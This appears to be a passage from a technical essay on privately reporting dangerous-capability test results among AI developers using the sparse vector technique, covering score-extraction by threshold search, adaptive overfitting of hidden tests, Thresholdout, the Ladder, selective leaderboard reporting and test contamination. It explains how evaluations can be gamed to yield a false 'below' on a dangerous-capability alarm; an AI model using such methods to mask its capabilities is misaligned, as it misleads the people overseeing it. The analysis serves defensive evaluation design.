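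Deletion handles A's repeated alarms much as retiring a test would, but it distorts answers about new models as well as answers to follow-up questions. With k = 1, if the first version passes 131 of 200 items, only 69 are left for the next version to pass, so a partner will almost certainly hear "below" even if the new model is more dangerous. Openly retiring the test would avoid this mistake.

The constants in the proof are a more serious obstacle. For an internal privacy setting ε₀, the total ε is

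75(k + 1)ε₀/ln(1/δ) + 25ε₀,

with a total failure probability of 3δ. For k = 1, δ at one in a million and a total ε of 1, A must set ε₀ to about 0.028. The formula for the large noise then gives a scale of about 31,000 items (own calculation), more than six times the length of even a 5,000-item test. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to show how the error grows as datasets become very large, so a tighter analysis might reduce these constants. It would have to reduce the noise by a factor of several thousand to compete with a separate run for each test.

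Separate runs therefore solve the problem of recurring alarms for a fixed set of tests, but not for adaptive follow-up questions. The developers most need the sparse vector technique for these follow-ups, which are also where "above" answers are most common. For example, B asks about turning flaws into attacks because an alarm about finding flaws has made another "above" more likely. If B then raises the threshold step by step, nearly every answer will be "above" until the threshold passes A's score.

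## What repeated threshold questions reveal about scores and test items

B can avoid most of those "above" answers by starting at the top and lowering the threshold. Suppose A's model passes 3,720 of the 5,000 items on a long virology test, or 74.4%, and A runs AboveThreshold at ε = 1. B asks whether the model passed at least 90%, then 89%, then 88%, and so on. A answers "below" sixteen times, then "above" at 74%, which ends the run. B now knows that the score is almost certainly between 74% and 75%, and A has used only as much of its budget as a single alarm uses. The noise in one comparison is typically about 6 items and each step is 50 items, so the search ends at the right step more than 99% of the time (own calculation).

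A has kept its promise about privacy loss, since the answers still reveal very little about whether the model passed item 57. But A could not truthfully have told its partners that they would learn only whether the model had crossed the alarm threshold. That promise would cover the whole score, and the protection weakens as more items change. Scores of 3,720 and 3,000 differ in at least 720 items, so at ε = 1 the probability of an answer could differ by a factor of up to e^720, a bound too loose to protect the score.

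The recovered score also helps B guess individual results. If the model had passed 95% of the items, B could be 95% confident that it passed item 57. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because B could have made the same guess if A had left item 57 out of the test (own reasoning).

### Publishing the distance above the threshold

A can also reveal its score in a single answer without any extra privacy loss. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Free Gap Information from the Differentially Private Sparse Vector and Noisy Max* that a data holder who answers "above" can also publish the gap between the noisy count and the noisy threshold. They credit the discovery to an earlier team that used program-verification software.

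In the first worked example, A's noisy count was 127.8 and its noisy threshold was 121.4, so the gap was 6.4. B can add this gap to the official threshold of 120 to get an estimate of 126.4, while the true count was 131.

The gap is safe to publish because of the shifts already used in the privacy proof. Let q be the true count on one dataset and q′ the count on its neighbour, with noise ν on the count and ρ on the threshold T. To get the same answers on the neighbour, the proof raises ρ by 1 and ν by 1 + q − q′, which is at most 2. The gap on the neighbour is then

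(q′ + ν + 1 + q − q′) − (T + ρ + 1) = (q + ν) − (T + ρ),

exactly as before. The shifts that reproduce the "above" also reproduce the gap, so the factor of e^ε already covers both.

The same shifts change the noisy count from q + ν to q + ν + 1, so the proof fails for a data holder who publishes the count. Roth's 2011 version contains this error. Unlike a given noisy count, a gap of 6.4 could occur with any noisy threshold.

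The gap helps a safety team tell a marginal alarm from a serious one. By Ding and colleagues' formula, the noise raises an estimate by more than about 10 items 5% of the time (own calculation), so an estimate of 126.4 leaves some doubt about whether the model reached 120. The doubt is greater after a long run of questions, because each question is another chance for upward noise to cause a false alarm.

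A developer that wants to hide its score cannot safely publish the gap. B can ask whether the model passed at least zero items, get the answer "above", and read the approximate score from the gap. The table compares four ways to find the score of 3,720, each with a total privacy loss of ε = 1 (own calculations).

| Method | Questions | Typical error, in items |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold 50 items at a time from 4,500 | 17 | 14 |
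| Lower it one item at a time from 4,500 | About 775 | 6 |
| Ask about a threshold of zero and read the gap | 1 | 6 |
| Ask A for its count with Laplace noise | 1 | 1.4 |

Ding and colleagues also offer a version that could help with recurring alarms. It first tests each count with extra noise and, if the result is far above the threshold, outputs "above" using half the usual share of the privacy budget. In their experiments, about 40% of the budget was left after the planned number of alarms. However, the output also shows how much budget each alarm used, so partners can tell which scores were probably far above the threshold.

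### What a "below" tells a competitor

The original aim was for B to hear "below" about a 200-item test without being able to tell a score of 118 from a score of 30. One question at a threshold of 120 comes close to this, because "below" is only about 1.5 times as likely with a score of 30 as with a score of 118. But if B asks the same question 20 times and hears only "below", those answers are about 40 times as likely with a score of 30 as with 118 (own calculations). B could also lower the threshold to 100, where the answer for a score of 118 would almost always be "above".

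On the 5,000-item test, even one "below" practically rules out any score more than one percentage point above the threshold. How much B learns also depends on what it expected. If B was 90% sure that A's unreleased model had crossed, it learns much more from a "below", which may change its plans, than from an "above". A leading developer could learn from four "below" answers that it has no close rival, and use them to decide how long it can safely hold back a product.

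### One fixed threshold for each test

The group can stop these searches by fixing one threshold for each test and allowing one answer for each version of a model. A stores that answer and repeats it if anyone asks again. The group must also fix the question, because shifting the count has the same effect as moving the threshold, as Lyu and colleagues noted. If B may word its own questions, it can get around the fixed threshold by asking about "items passed, plus 500".

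B could also estimate the score by changing the subset of items it asks about. With the threshold fixed at 3,000 correct answers, B could start with a random 3,000 of the 5,000 items and keep adding more until the response was "above". This would happen at about 4,030 items, which implies a score of about 74.4%, usually to within half a percentage point (own calculation).

With a fixed question, partners can't tell a model that barely crossed the threshold from one that passed every item, and they get no warning as a model approaches it. The group could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on three thresholds, say 60%, 75% and 90%, which would place each score in one of four bands. With one threshold or three, partners can no longer ask adaptive questions about scores, and A is back to a fixed list of tests, for which ordinary Laplace noise is the better choice.

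### How answers wear out a hidden test

A's scores are secret, and B may also be keeping the test items secret from A. Repeated answers can make such a hidden test less useful even if A never sees an item. If A adjusts its model after each answer and keeps the changes that help, the model will gradually fit those particular items and its score will no longer measure the skill being tested.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an extreme example from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. For a test with yes-or-no answers, the attack is:

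1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list agrees with the true answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. On a 5,000-item test, someone who knew nothing about the subject would reach a final score of about 60% with 1,000 random lists (own calculation). In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the score rose on the 4,000 items that determined the leaderboard, but the final answers were no better than guesses on another 8,000 items.

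The attacker doesn't need exact scores, because step 2 uses only "above" or "below" 50%. But about half of those answers would be "above", so a mechanism with a cutoff of 3 would usually stop after about six questions.

Unlike a competition entrant, a developer facing an alarm threshold may want a low score. A can get one with the same attack by keeping the lists that scored below 50%. More plausibly, an honest team might try several safety-training recipes, keep the one that gets a "below" result, and wrongly conclude that the model has lost the dangerous skill (own reasoning).

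### Why private answers protect a test

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) that differential privacy limits this problem. If changing one item hardly changes the answers, it also hardly changes the model that A builds in response to them, so A can't tailor the model closely to individual items. The proof assumes that the test is a random sample from a large population of similar items and that A learns about the sample only through the private answers.

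The theorem requires a much smaller ε than the developers have been using. To ensure that the final model's score on 5,000 items is within five percentage points of its score on the whole population, the total ε must be below about 0.05. The chance of failure is then at most about one in 60,000. AboveThreshold would have to add noise of typically about 128 items, or 2.6 percentage points, which is tolerable on a test this long. On a 200-item test, the theorem gives no useful guarantee of accuracy within five points (own calculations).

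A second paper by the same team, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives another argument, better suited to threshold questions. If a model is chosen without feedback, the probability that its score on n items differs from its population score by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). Feedback multiplies this bound by at most the number of different answer sequences A could have received. If A asks 100 questions and at most three come out "above", there are about 167,000 possible sequences. For n = 5,000 and τ = 0.05, the chance of a misleading score is still below one in 200,000 (own calculation).

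This argument also works for exact answers, so a limit on alarms can protect a test from wear without any noise. If all 100 answers could be "above", there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences and the argument would give no guarantee. The limit on alarms therefore makes the sparse vector technique good at preserving tests, though it also makes the technique awkward as a warning system. The protection weakens each time the group reopens a test with a new limit.

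### Reusable holdouts and the Ladder

In machine learning, a holdout is a set of data that developers keep back to check a model after training. Dwork and colleagues used the sparse vector technique to build one that developers can use many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works with a visible training set and a hidden holdout:

1. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm computes its average score on both sets.
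2. If the two averages differ by less than a noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training score.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with noise added, and uses one unit of a fixed "overfitting" budget.
4. It stops answering when that budget runs out.

The first experiment tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records with random labels, so no classifier could really do better than 50%. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout both to choose 500 variables and to check the result got a reported accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate. In a second experiment, where 20 variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout. The settings were looser than the proof requires, so the evidence that it worked is partly empirical.

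The developers could use this with a public practice test and a hidden test in an enclave. A would get its practice score back unless the hidden score was noticeably different. Here "above" means that practice results are no longer reliable. That should be rare for an honest developer, whereas crossings of capability thresholds have become common. The sparse vector technique may therefore be more useful for maintaining the group's tests than for reporting their results (own reasoning).

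The group could also use the sparse vector technique to decide when to replace a test. In their first paper, Dwork and colleagues answer questions from one test set and use the technique to compare those answers with a separate hidden set. When the two diverge, they discard the first set and start a new one. Their proof would require more than 600,000 items for a tolerance of ten percentage points and a single replacement (own calculation), so the group would need experiments to show that smaller tests are enough.

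Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, needs no noise. It keeps each entrant's best score so far and publishes a new one only if it is higher by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Only a small number of improvements are possible, which also keeps the number of possible answer sequences small. For k submissions and n items, the worst error grows roughly as ((log k)/n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it grows with √k. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions, the rankings barely changed. The proved error bound is much looser, at about 20 percentage points for 1,000 submissions on 5,000 items (own calculation).

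The Ladder would keep reporting a developer's previous high score, so a developer trying to lower its score would learn nothing from it. That protects the test, but it would also hide a real improvement in safety. Entrants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the test could need five times as many items if five developers pooled their answers.

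### Choosing which model to submit

Companies do test many variants and choose which results to show. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. A few favoured companies could withdraw scores they disliked, which pushed their published scores upward. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to the site.)

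An alarm system could suffer from the opposite bias. Suppose ten variants of A's model each pass 125 of 200 items, with the threshold at 120. Each has about an 18% chance of being reported as "below" at ε = 1, so the chance that at least one is reported "below" is 86% (own calculation). If B's test is hidden in an enclave, ten runs would use ε = 10, so a budget of 1 would stop A after the first. If A holds a copy of the test, it can run any number of private trials without using any of the privacy budget.

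The budget also doesn't determine which result A must report. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every submitted score and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. The five developers would need similar rules, and a record of every test run to enforce them.

Feedback can also help a company that doesn't cheat on individual scores. The Arena gives companies users' prompts as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. One-word answers would give A far less to train on, provided that the enclave also hid the test items.

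### Test items in the training data

A model can also do well because the test was in its training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near those of models trained without the test when there were ten copies or fewer, but jumped at about 100 copies. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions rather than become better at mathematics.

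Even one copy of the test in the training data usually made its solutions more predictable to the model than unlimited training on clean text would have, according to the researchers' fitted curves. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest model tested had only 344 million parameters, so the figure of 100 copies may not apply to leading models.

A privacy budget can't limit this kind of contamination, because the test items reach the model through its training data without anyone asking a question. If the evaluators also kept a reworded copy of the test hidden, it would help partners tell whether an "above" came from memorised answers or a real increase in danger.

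Another option is to use each hidden test only once. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate new tests from recent research papers every six months, then publish and retire them. Models can't adapt to a test between runs, and outsiders can check the results afterwards. But software makes these tests by shuffling or removing sentences from the papers, which is far easier than writing new problems in virology or cyberattack. The five developers would have to pay experts to write new tests, and keep the old ones secret because publishing them could be dangerous.
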